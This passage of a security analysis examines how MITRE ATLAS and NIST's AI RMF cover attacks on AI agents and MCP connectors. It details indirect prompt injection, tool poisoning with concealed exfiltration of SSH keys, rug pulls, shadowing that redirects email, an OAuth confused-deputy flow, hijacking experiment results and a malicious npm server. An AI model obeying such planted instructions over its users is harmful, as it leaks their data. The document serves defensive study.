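# Gaps in MITRE ATLAS and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework for threats to AI agents and connector protocols

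## The two frameworks before AI agents, 2020 to 2024

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the ways people attack artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Security teams use it to work out what an attacker might do to a system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems. Organisations use it to decide who manages which risks, and how.

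ATLAS and the AI RMF both date from a time when most AI systems gave answers and left people to act on them. An AI agent is an AI model running inside software that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools, over several steps. A tool is any function or service that the agent can call, such as sending email, querying a database or running code. Security researchers have since found many ways to make agents act against their owners' interests, and some of these had no obvious place in either framework. How many, and how much this matters, depends on what counts as a gap and on the date, because MITRE revises ATLAS several times a year and NIST adds documents to the AI RMF.

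### An office assistant with three tools

A company might give its sales staff an assistant that can read email, query a customer database and send messages. The assistant is built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text in response to text. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a short structured request that contains the tool's name and the values it needs. The surrounding software, not the model itself, runs the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then produces either another tool call or an answer. An instruction such as "Reply to the customers who wrote overnight" may take a dozen rounds, and no person has to check anything between the first and the last.

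The assistant is vulnerable because the model receives the user's request, the company's standing instructions and the contents of every email as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from information. A stranger could send an email that ends by telling the assistant to look up the company's largest customers and forward their contact details to an outside address. If the model obeys, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the model will read so that it follows them instead of its user. (In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system himself.) The stranger needs no password, because the assistant already has permission to query the database and send messages. Security engineers use an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that is tricked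 into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

For much of 2023 and 2024, developers connected tools to models one at a time or built them for a single vendor's scheme, such as OpenAI's plugins for ChatGPT. A connector protocol instead gives agents a shared set of rules for finding and calling tools or communicating with other agents. The AI company Anthropic released one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. In MCP, the office assistant is the host, the application that the user sees. The host runs several clients, each of which maintains a connection to one server. Servers offer tools and data, so the assistant might have one server for the mailbox, another for the customer database and a third for messaging. When a client connects, it requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification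 of its inputs. The host passes this list to the model, which chooses tools from it. Whoever runs a server therefore writes part of what the model reads, and within months researchers were building attacks that exploited this.

### How MITRE built ATLAS

ATLAS is based on ATT&CK, MITRE's threat matrix for conventional computer systems. A threat matrix is a table of attacker behaviour. Each column is a goal, which MITRE calls a tactic, and lists the techniques attackers use to achieve it. For example, phishing is a technique listed under the tactic "Initial Access". In 2023, ATT&CK contained more than 300 techniques under 14 tactics (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*). Defenders use it mainly to find out which known techniques their monitoring and security tools would miss. An omission from the matrix can therefore do real damage,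 because a team that audits its defences technique by technique will not look for an attack that isn't listed.

In 2020 MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations applied the same design to machine learning in the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. It became ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) in June 2021, when MITRE (2021) launched a public website with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics came directly from ATT&CK. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on one, are specific to AI.

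MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, the public repository behind the website, holds four main kinds of entry. Tactics and techniques work as they do in ATT&CK. A mitigation is a defensive measure, which MITRE links to the techniques it counters. A case study describes one attack and maps it to the matrix.

ATLAS requires evidence for each entry, though the standard is not especially high. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as based on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. Ee and colleagues quote the ATLAS website, which adds "the state of the possible from academic research". MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for July 2026, labels every case study as an incident or an exercise, and 12 of the first 17 are exercises. In one exercise, researchers at Palo Alto Networks got malware traffic past a deep-learning detector. In one of the five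 incidents, two people in China defeated a tax office's facial recognition and fraudulently collected $77 million. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records that in September 2025 MITRE began to openly grade the evidence for each technique as Feasible (research settings), Demonstrated (red-team work on realistic systems) or Realized (use by an actual threat actor).

Requiring evidence of a technique before cataloguing it causes delay. On 28 January 2023 the researcher Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp attacked MathGPT, a website that answered mathematics questions by having the model GPT-3 write Python code and then running it. He typed instructions in place of a question and obtained the site's secret key for GPT-3. MITRE dates its case study of the attack to 1 March 2023 and the technique "LLM Prompt Injection" to 25 October, nine months after the attack. Of the first 17 case studies, this was the only one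 in which the model's output ran as code. Many of the others concern models that classify inputs, such as malware detectors, spam filters and face recognition systems, where the attacker wants only a wrong label.

The October 2023 additions to ATLAS came close to covering agent security. MITRE and Microsoft announced them on 6 November with three supporting case studies, including one on MathGPT. Another described how a malicious website, read through a ChatGPT plugin, could take control of a chat session and send the conversation history to an attacker. The attack on the office assistant is very nearly the same, with an email in place of the website, so ATLAS already had material relevant to agents before 2025.

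The matrix seems to have changed little over the following year. MITRE issued releases in January, March and October 2024, but its 2026 file dates the technique "LLM Data Leakage" to October 2023 and the next-numbered technique to March 2025. The threat-sharing project MISP converted MITRE's data for its own users, and its copy, which was online by November 2024, preserves the wording of the period. It contains 46 techniques and 36 sub-techniques under 14 tactics, with 19 mitigations. The copy is good evidence of what MITRE had written about prompt injection and plugins. Because it has no ATLAS version number and may predate the October 2024 release, it is weaker evidence of what was still missing at the end of 2024.

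### How NIST built the AI RMF

NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023 as a living document, subject to regular review. It has no matrix and describes no attackers. NIST's introductory slides present the framework as a voluntary resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. They describe risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. The event may be an attack, a biased decision or an ordinary malfunction. The framework's definition of an AI system includes machines with "varying levels of autonomy", so the office assistant falls within its scope.

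The core of the AI RMF consists of four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and organisational culture. Map covers the setting in which a system will run and what could go wrong there. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks identified under Map, and Manage covers ranking them, responding to them and recovering from failures. The functions contain 19 categories, which are divided into 72 subcategories that each state an outcome. Govern 1.5, for example, calls for planned monitoring and periodic review of the risk management process, with clear roles and a set frequency. The organisation chooses the frequency and method.

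In its discussion of what makes a system trustworthy, the AI RMF briefly lists adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misjudges them), data poisoning, and the theft of models or training data as common security concerns. It does not mention prompt injection. NIST published the framework less than two months after ChatGPT's public release.

NIST adapts its general frameworks to particular technologies through profiles, and in July 2024 it published one for generative AI, under the number NIST AI 600-1. The Generative AI Profile identifies 12 risks that generative models create or make worse:

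- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning confident false statements
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance on a system
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
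- value chain and component integration

Roughly 200 suggested actions follow, each under a subcategory of the AI RMF. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) presents them as proposals for organisations to adapt to their own goals and priorities.

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF does not mention prompt injection, but the profile added it to the framework in July 2024. The profile's passage on information security distinguishes direct from indirect injection and notes that researchers had already used the indirect kind to steal proprietary data and run malicious code remotely. However, most of the profile's 12 risks concern the text or images a model produces, or what went into making the model. None of the risk headings covers the authority an organisation gives a system by letting it act.

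### What counts as a gap

Ee and colleagues classify the AI RMF as a functional framework, which lists activities that an organisation must perform, and ATLAS as a threat-based one, which compiles what attackers do. In their account, it is hard to judge whether the activities in a functional framework cover the threats, and a threat-based framework is of little use when no attacker caused the harm.

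MITRE set out to list attacks and NIST did not, so the absence of a named attack means less in the AI RMF than in ATLAS. An organisation that tested its system well under the AI RMF's Measure function might discover indirect prompt injection without having read the term. This defence of the AI RMF has limits, however. A framework that names no particular danger could be said to cover any danger, and an organisation with no security specialists will get very little from an instruction to evaluate security.

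Writers use "gap" for at least four situations, and an argument about one often fails for another. The simplest is a threat with no entry in the framework. For example, some agents keep notes from one session to the next, and an attacker who plants an instruction in those notes can steer the agent's work long afterwards. In the 2024 copy of ATLAS, MITRE describes the effects of a prompt injection as lasting through an interactive session and does not mention longer-lasting effects. MITRE did not add a technique for poisoning an agent's memory until September 2025.

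In other cases, an entry exists but is too general to act on. ATLAS's entry on tools in this period, "LLM Plugin Compromise", covers every misuse of every tool in two short paragraphs, whether the tool retrieves a document or executes code. An operator can classify an attack under it afterwards but would struggle to derive a test plan from it.

Some ATLAS entries also list no defence. MITRE links each of the 19 mitigations in the 2024 copy to the techniques it counters, but none is linked to prompt injection, plugin compromise or data leakage from an LLM.

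Lastly, a threat may lie outside the framework's purpose. If the office assistant misreads a request and sends one customer's records to another, no attacker is involved, so ATLAS has no entry for the accident and does not need one. The AI RMF covers it directly. In 2023 MITRE expanded its sharing of incident reports to include reliability, safety and privacy failures, but that work is separate from the ATLAS matrix.

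### The office assistant at the end of 2024

A security officer at the sales company might ask in December 2024 what could go wrong with the assistant. The officer would need to identify the attack that begins with the stranger's email. It has three steps: the email's instructions reach the assistant, the assistant queries the database, and the customer list leaves the company.

ATLAS covers the first step well. Under LLM Prompt Injection, MITRE describes malicious prompts that "cause the LLM to act in unintended ways", and the sub-technique "Indirect" covers prompts that arrive in "text or multimedia pulled from databases or websites". These sources are plainly examples, so the sub-technique can cover email even though it isn't listed. The entry sits under four tactics, including Initial Access and Privilege Escalation, so the officer would also learn that an injection can be the start of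 a longer intrusion. Many people in 2024 still thought of prompt injection as a way to make chatbots say rude things, and reading the entry would have corrected that view.

The database query falls under LLM Plugin Compromise. MITRE warns there that adversaries may use their access to an LLM "to compromise connected plugins", take advantage of connected data sources and retrieve sensitive information. The substance is right, but the word "compromise" is misleading. In the stranger's attack, the mailbox, the database and the messaging service all work as their makers intended, and each receives a valid request from a program entitled to make it. An officer who read the entry literally would inspect the three tools for vulnerabilities, find none and feel reassured. The fault lies in combining a tool that brings in text from strangers, one that holds private data and one that can reach the outside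 world. The entry doesn't address such combinations, or whose authority a tool call carries. In September 2025 MITRE renamed the technique "AI Agent Tool Invocation", which describes the event better.

The third step only loosely fits the ATLAS technique LLM Data Leakage. That technique covers prompts that induce a model to reveal sensitive information, including information from connected data sources. The natural reading is that the model reveals it in a reply to the attacker. Here, the assistant instead sends a message through a tool, and its user may never see a trace of it. The September 2025 additions to ATLAS included a technique for stealing data through an agent's own tools.

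The officer could only reason about defences by analogy. The nearest mitigation in the 2024 copy is "Adversarial Input Detection", which blocks inputs that deviate from normal use. MITRE ties it to attacks such as evading a classifier or overloading a service. Other mitigations restrict access to stored models and data, or limit the number of queries a user can make. None requires a person to approve outgoing messages or reduces the tools available to the assistant once it has read something from outside the company, which are the measures that would have stopped the stranger.

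Three subcategories of the AI RMF bear most directly on the same officer's case. One of them, Measure 2.7, requires that the "security and resilience" of the system "are evaluated and documented". The officer would have to commission some kind of security test before the assistant went live and keep the results, but version 1.0 does not specify what the test should contain. A company could run a conventional penetration test of the servers, document it and satisfy the subcategory in good faith without ever sending the assistant a hostile email. The Generative AI Profile narrows this gap, since its suggested actions under Measure 2.7 include red-teaming against prompt injection. An officer who had read only the AI RMF might not have known to try this.

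Map 4.2 calls for "internal risk controls for components of the AI system, including third-party AI technologies". This helps the operator of an agent because it requires an inventory of who supplies the model, who runs the mail connector and what each can reach. But it lends itself to assessing components one at a time. An operator could attach a sensible control to each component and never ask whether text from the mailbox can cause the agent to send a message through a messaging service. Where an agent finds its tools through a protocol such as MCP, a server can also change its list of tools after the operator has completed the inventory.

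Under Map 3.5, processes for human oversight should be "defined, assessed, and documented" in line with the organisation's own policies. For the assistant, the question is at what point a person should step in. Requiring approval for every tool call would make the product useless, while a weekly review of the logs would detect a leak of the customer list only after it happened, possibly days later. Requiring approval for messages to outside addresses is probably the right choice, but all three options are compatible with Map 3.5.

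An officer using both documents would have done much better than one using either alone. The NIST framework's Measure 2.7 calls for testing, and ATLAS's entry on indirect prompt injection describes an attack to test for. But neither document, at the time, treated an assistant's permission to act as something an attacker could target or an organization could divide up or withhold.

### An early proposal to rebuild ATLAS

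People were dissatisfied with ATLAS before agents became the main reason. Ee and colleagues of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published their proposal in October 2023, and it circulated again as a preprint in August 2024. Although the preprint is dated 2024, they examined ATLAS as it stood in August 2023, before MITRE added the LLM techniques. MITRE added some of what they found missing within weeks of the October publication.

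Their complaint about structure still applied after that update. ATLAS had taken its columns from ATT&CK, which describes intrusions in which an attacker gets into a network, establishes a presence, extends that access and only then acts. Attacks on models did not follow that sequence. Prompt injection, their example, needs no unauthorised access and can succeed through a public interface. They suggested goals closer to the language of machine learning practitioners, such as "Compromise Training Pipeline" and "Bypass Guardrails". They also suggested merging several of the exploratory columns and perhaps renaming Exfiltration "Model Theft" or "Model Replication". They acknowledged that MITRE had built ATLAS to be familiar to security researchers, and that a new vocabulary would make it less so unless somebody mapped it back to ATT&CK.

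They also wanted to expand ATLAS from attacks on a model ("effect on model") to include the use of models to harm other people and systems ("effect on world"). In August 2023 the closest match in ATLAS was a single technique, "System Misuse for External Effect", which they judged too high-level for the purpose. In principle the expanded scheme would have covered the office assistant, since "effect on world" included harm that follows from a successful attack on a model. But their examples were of disinformation, offensive hacking and weapons research. They discussed agents mostly as tools that might make a malicious person's work easier, and hardly at all as systems belonging to a victim.

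MITRE kept the ATT&CK columns. In the July 2026 file, 14 of the 16 tactics still carry a reference to their ATT&CK counterpart, the same number as at the launch in 2021. For agents this was arguably the better choice. The attack that starts with the stranger's email goes through entry, escalation and theft in the order an ATT&CK analyst would expect, and an attacker who can plant instructions in an agent's memory has a foothold in the conventional sense. Ee and colleagues had allowed for this when they wrote that future attacks on AI might be far more complex than those they could observe. "Bypass Guardrails", on the other hand, would have been a poor label for an attack in which the assistant does only what it has permission to do.

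Their criticism of the NIST framework has held up better. They thought the AI RMF was the most usable starting point available, but they wanted it supplemented with a detailed catalogue of controls, modelled on NIST's own SP 800-53, which lists about 1,000 specific security measures for conventional systems in 20 families. They found no equivalent for AI. Such a control might require a person's approval before the office assistant sends customer data outside the company. That is much more than Map 3.5 requires, and it is an instruction a security officer can carry out.

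## Connector protocols and the first attacks on them, November 2024 to autumn 2025

The sales company's assistant has servers for the mailbox, the customer database and messaging. If the staff also want to quote prices in foreign currencies, they can use MCP to add a fourth server, a currency converter from a developer nobody at the company knows, without rewriting the assistant. That developer then takes part in an exchange where every step relies on something nobody has checked.

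### An MCP exchange, step by step

The MCP specification uses MUST for binding requirements and SHOULD for recommendations. Most of its early protections for users were recommendations.

To start the exchange, the host creates a client for the converter, and the client sends an "initialize" request with its protocol version, capabilities and name. The server replies with the same kind of information about itself, and the client confirms with a short notification. Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025), which specifies this step, defines the server's name as text that the server supplies. Nothing in the messages proves that the name is genuine. The host can verify a remote server's web address, but a local server is whatever program the user installed.

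The client then requests the list of tools. Under the first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), a tool's inputs follow a formal schema, and software can check a call against it. The tool's description is free text that software cannot check in the same way, so the client accepts what the server says the tool does. A server that has declared that it announces changes to its tool list SHOULD send a notice when the list changes. The host therefore relies on the server to report its own changes.

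Next, the host puts the descriptions from all the servers into the model's context, the text the model works from. The architecture pages of the Model Context Protocol make the host responsible for combining this material and state the principle that servers should not read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. Each server does have a separate connection, but the descriptions all end up in the same context, where the model cannot reliably recognize that a currency converter should not give instructions about email.

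When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the call. The host treats the values in the call as what the user wanted. A person SHOULD always be able to refuse a call, and the client SHOULD show that person the inputs before sending them. But the protocol does not prescribe how to involve the user, and a developer can leave the confirmation out.

Finally, the server returns a result, and the host adds it to the context. The client SHOULD validate results before the model receives them. The server MUST sanitise its outputs, but it is unclear what that would mean for a mailbox server, which is supposed to deliver emails as written. If an email contains a stranger's instructions, a non-malicious server will pass them on.

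In the 2024 text, all the binding duties fall on the server, which must check inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. These duties protect users against careless but honest servers. They do little against dishonest ones, because catching those depends on the client, whose duties are not binding.

### Attacks through results, and NIST's hijacking experiment

An attack through a tool's result does not require a malicious server. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released on 17 January 2025, less than two months after MCP, reports how well such attacks worked in an experiment by a NIST centre. The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute and now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses "agent hijacking" for an indirect prompt injection that leads an agent into unintended, harmful actions. The experiment did not involve MCP, but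 the attack is the same whichever protocol delivers the text.

The staff used AgentDojo, a test suite from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank, each with its own tools. In every trial the agent receives a legitimate task and, while carrying it out, encounters data that contains a malicious task. One Slack task in the UK AI Security Institute's *AgentDojo* documentation asks the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to Alice. A malicious Slack task is to gather the messages from every channel and post them to an outside website. The hijacking counts as a success if the agent completes the malicious task.

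The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to such attacks on AgentDojo. The strongest attack already in the suite succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had red-teamers write new attacks for this model. The red-teamers developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on held-out tasks, so that overfitting would not inflate the results. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

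Both measurements used the same model. The 11% figure measured its resistance to attacks that were already public, and a company that treated it as a measure of safety would have badly underestimated the risk from an attacker willing to go beyond those.

CAISI also added malicious tasks with more serious consequences, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. Across five tasks, ranging from a harmless email to a ransom scheme, an average of 57% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost never have failed. The lower figure suggests that attacks worked far more often for some tasks than for others, and CAISI's task-by-task results also varied widely. For the office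 assistant, the repeated figure is more relevant because a stranger can send 25 emails for free.

Those percentages are for a 2024 model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from early 2026, reports newer government results from a public competition run by the company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. This is not a success rate, so it cannot show whether models had become safer since the 81% result. The models differed sharply in how many attacks got through, and the more capable ones were not always more robust. Attacks that beat a robust model often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A company could therefore reduce its risk by choosing its model carefully, but could not eliminate it.

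NIST had also begun to document what it knew about agents. In March 2025 it published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes defences, which makes it closer to ATLAS than to the AI RMF. It borrows its concepts of security and resilience from the AI RMF but is a separate document, so a company could work through the AI RMF without reading it.

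The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues deserves more credit than critics of NIST usually give it. They explain that hostile text can hijack an agent into running code or stealing data. Under the heading "Compromising connected resources", they describe an attacker who prompts a model in an email client to forward emails to his own inbox. This is the same as the stranger's attack on the office assistant, except that it doesn't involve the customer database. They also describe an email that spreads like a worm by making the model send similar emails to all the user's contacts.

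They suggest that designers plan for injections to occur, because no existing defence stops them all. Designers could, for example, divide the work between several models with different permissions. The section on agents is only two paragraphs long and describes research on agent security as still in its early stages.

### Three attacks through tool descriptions

In NIST's taxonomy, indirect injections typically arrive in documents and web pages that an agent reads. On 1 April 2025, twelve days after NIST's editorial board approved that text, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs showed that an agent's list of tools could also carry an injection. The company's *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for this attack.

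Tool poisoning could work on the office assistant through the currency converter, without a hostile email. The salesperson sees a tool that converts currencies. The model reads the full description, which includes an instruction to look up the company's largest customers first and put their contact details in an input called "note", supposedly because the conversion will otherwise fail. The model queries the database and calls the converter, whose server receives the customer list along with the sum to convert.

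Beurer-Kellner and Fischer used a tool that adds two numbers. In its description, they instructed the model to read two files and pass on their contents in an input called "sidenote". One file held the settings for the user's MCP servers, which often include credentials. The other held a private SSH key, which is used to log in to other computers. They also instructed the model not to mention the files and to explain the mathematics of addition at length. When they tried the tool with Cursor, a popular coding agent, the agent sent the contents of both files.

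Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid the part of the input that contained the key, even in the expanded view. Cursor had followed the recommendation to ask for confirmation but not the accompanying one to show the user what the tool would receive, so the user's approval gave little protection. Invariant Labs also named Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation service Zapier as susceptible, but the experiments in the report were all demonstrations on Cursor, with no victims.

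An officer who read every description in full before approving a tool would stop the poisoned converter, but a malicious server can show a harmless description until the officer approves it and then replace it. Invariant Labs called this a "rug pull" and compared it to a package in a software registry that turns malicious in a later version. The protocol's notice of changes does not protect against this, because the attacker controls whether the server sends it.

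Invariant Labs described the rug pull on 1 April but did not demonstrate one. Eight days later Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, repeated the warning. He gave the example of a tool that looks safe on the first day but by the seventh has diverted the user's API keys (passwords for programs) to an attacker. As a defence, Invariant Labs proposed pinning, in which the client stores a fingerprint of the approved description and checks it before each use. Pinning would detect a rewritten description, but not a change to a remote server's code that left the description the same.

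In their other experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer used one server to interfere with another's tool, an attack they called shadowing. They connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious one that offered to add numbers. The adding tool's description contained the false claim that, while the tool was present, every email had to go to the attacker's address "to prevent proxying issues", with the real recipient named in the body. Cursor then sent all emails to that address, even when the user had specified someone else.

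This works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool. In the office, the converter's description could divert every quotation the sales staff send, and the log would show only normal use of the messaging tool. An officer investigating the leak would probably start with the supplier of the messaging server, who had done nothing wrong.

Shadowing depends more on connector protocols than the other attacks do, because it requires mixing tools from suppliers who have no relationship with one another. The protocol's maintainers later accepted the general point, describing risk on their blog as "a property of the session, not of any single server" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They also quoted a reader's suggestion that each tool carry labels stating whether it reads private data, is exposed to untrusted content or can send data out, so that the host could refuse to allow all three in one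 session. The scheme depends on who writes the labels, because the supplier of a malicious tool is unlikely to label it as dangerous. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), the June 2025 text on the subject, requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

### Access tokens and the confused deputy

An attacker can also get the customer list without deceiving the model. Suppose the company keeps its customer records with a commercial cloud service, and the MCP server for the database is a proxy that fetches them. The proxy uses OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise one program to act for them at another service without giving that program their password. Once the person consents, the login service issues a code, which the program exchanges for an access token that works for anyone who presents it.

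Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) sets out how this arrangement can fail. The cloud service's login page recognises the proxy by a single fixed identifier, whichever MCP client is using it. The proxy, meanwhile, allows new clients to register themselves. An attack then runs as follows:

1. A salesperson logs in through the proxy and consents. The login service leaves a cookie in the salesperson's browser, recording that this person has approved the proxy.
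2. The attacker registers a client of his own with the proxy and gives his own web address for replies.
3. He sends the salesperson a link that starts a login for that client.
4. The salesperson clicks. The login service finds the cookie, recognises the proxy's identifier and skips the consent page.
5. The proxy receives the approval and sends an authorisation code of its own to the attacker's address.
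6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and reads the customer records as the salesperson.

The confused deputy here is the proxy. The model plays no part in the attack, so a filter for prompt injections would not detect it. The proxy can prevent the attack by recording which clients each user has approved and showing its own consent page for any new client before it contacts the login service.

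A related mistake is "token passthrough", in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it without checking. The server then cannot tell its clients apart, and the receiving service's logs may record the wrong identity. Someone with a stolen token can also use the server to extract data. Under the specification, a server MUST NOT accept a token that was not issued for it. The maintainers introduced their page of security practices with the June 2025 revision, according to that revision's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

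Software with the consent flaw was already in use. An early public record is GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025), dated 29 October. FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, had the flaw when it stood between clients and Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. According to Safety's *PyPI* (2025), an entry in another vulnerability database, FastMCP did not tie a client and its reply address to the consent the user had given, so an attacker's client could receive a code issued for the victim. Every version before 2.13.0 had the flaw, which GitLab rates 8 out of 10 for severity. GitLab's record describes a possible attack and reports no actual theft.

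The same kind of error appeared again in FastMCP. In March 2026, GitLab's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) reported that FastMCP had issued tokens for a general base address instead of the specific server the client requested. In April, CVE Program's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) described a second confused deputy in FastMCP, this time through GitHub's login, which also skips the consent page for programs the user has already approved. Proxy developers have to handle consent correctly for each login service, because each remembers approvals differently.

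### A malicious package on npm

Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine, and people install them from public registries such as npm, which distributes JavaScript packages. Postmark, a commercial email service, maintains an MCP server that lets agents send email. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that a developer had copied Postmark's code, added a line that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer's own address, and published the result on npm as "postmark-mcp". Koi called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

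If the office assistant had sent its messages through this package, the model would have made a correct call and received a correct confirmation, but the email would have gone to both the customer and the developer. The attack did not require changing the tool's description, so pinning the description would not have prevented it. Confirmation prompts would not have prevented it either, because the salesperson would have seen the right recipient and text.

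The malicious line first appeared in version 1.0.16, which the developer released on 17 September, according to The Hacker News (2025). He deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but deletion does not remove copies already installed.

The scale of the harm is uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use and treated these as 300 organisations sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily, which Koi presents as a guess. Downloads are a poor measure of how many organisations were affected, since one company may download a package many times. Koi stresses that users came to trust the package over 15 clean versions and compares the pattern to tools that stay legitimate for months. But in *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency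 team, dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, the developer built up very little trust, and the package's borrowed name probably attracted more users than its record did. The theft mechanism is not in doubt, because the line was in the published code.

### How the frameworks covered these attacks in mid-2025

In the summer of 2025, a security officer would have consulted the April 2025 release of ATLAS, which was current until August according to MITRE's release list. Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* (2025), a Japanese guide dated 17 June, shows that ATLAS still listed LLM Prompt Injection, both direct and indirect, and LLM Plugin Compromise. From NIST, the officer had version 1.0 of the AI RMF, its Generative AI Profile and the new taxonomy. The FastMCP and postmark-mcp cases came to light only that autumn, so these documents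 could not be expected to name them. The fair test is whether the documents would have led the officer to look for such attacks.

| Attack | ATLAS, April 2025 release | AI RMF 1.0 and Generative AI Profile | AI 100-2 E2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tool description | Entry too general | Too general | Entry too general, but with useful defences |
| Tool changed after approval | No entry | Too general | No entry |
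| One server's tool interfering with another's | No entry for the interference | Too general | Entry too general |
| Confused deputy through access tokens | Outside its purpose | Too general | Outside its purpose |
| Malicious package | Entry too general | Broadly covered, without detail | Outside its purpose |

ATLAS partly covered poisoned tool descriptions, because it had an entry for indirect prompt injection and Invariant Labs classed tool poisoning as a special form of that attack. But MITRE's examples were databases and websites, so a tester who followed them would plant instructions in an email or on a web page and never open the list of tools. The Generative AI Profile's call for red-teaming against prompt injection had the same weakness. AI 100-2 was more useful because some of its defences limit what a hijacked model can do, whatever the source of the instructions. MITRE later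 gave tool poisoning its own entry.

Rug pulls, in which a tool changes after it has been approved, exposed a different weakness. ATLAS's description of its Persistence tactic, which MITRE last revised in April 2025, gives poisoned training data and manipulated models as examples of what attackers leave behind. A rug pull gives an attacker a similar foothold without altering either. The officer could extend the periodic review in the AI RMF's Govern 1.5 to tools, but a review every three months is too infrequent to protect against a server that can rewrite a tool's description between two calls.

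An officer using LLM Plugin Compromise and the AI RMF's Map 4.2 would examine tools one at a time, and so might miss shadowing, in which the converter steered the messaging tool. An analyst of conventional networks might compare this to lateral movement, an intruder's progress from one system to the next, but MITRE did not add a column for lateral movement to ATLAS until 27 October 2025.

The access-token attack is weak evidence of a gap in ATLAS, because the flaw is not specific to AI. GitLab files the FastMCP flaw under "Improper Authentication", a long-standing category in CWE, MITRE's own list of software weaknesses, and a competent web application tester could have found it. Vassilev and colleagues likewise cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. The danger is that a company that gives its MCP servers to an AI security team, and gives that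 team only AI frameworks, might never have a web specialist examine them.

The malicious postmark-mcp package also fit poorly into existing threat categories. Vassilev and colleagues name third-party plugins as a new dependency in AI supply chains but confine their analysis to poisoned data and models. In the November 2024 copy of ATLAS, MITRE divides supply-chain compromise into hardware, machine-learning software, data and models. An email connector could count as machine-learning software, but MITRE's description of that category concerns machine-learning frameworks and open-source implementations of algorithms. MITRE added agent techniques in September 2025, the month of the postmark-mcp theft, but none covered a malicious tool from an outside supplier.

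The AI RMF was most useful here, because following Map 4.2 means keeping an inventory of suppliers. An officer who had recorded every MCP server, its publisher and its version could have found postmark-mcp within minutes of the disclosure, and might have noticed earlier that the publisher was not Postmark. Koi complained that companies' MCP servers "don't appear in any asset inventory". Where that was true, the company had not followed existing AI RMF guidance.

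## How MITRE ATLAS added agent techniques, June 2025 to May 2026

Many of MITRE's first agent techniques came from Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents. In October 2024 Zenity launched the GenAI Attacks Matrix, an open-source catalogue of attacks that it had built on ATLAS. MITRE adapted entries from the catalogue in batches.

### Two batches from Zenity's catalogue

Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* lists eight techniques and four subtechniques in the first batch. Their ATLAS numbers fall between those of entries that MITRE dates to March and April 2025, so they were probably public by that summer. Half of the techniques concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's context. In RAG Poisoning, an attacker gets hostile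 content into the collection. In False RAG Entry Injection, the attacker writes part of a document so that the model mistakes it for a separate document.

Zenity's case study for this batch involved Microsoft 365 Copilot. An employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, and Copilot gives the attacker's account number and cites a reputable-looking file. The employee believes the answer and pays the attacker, who never needed a user account at the company.

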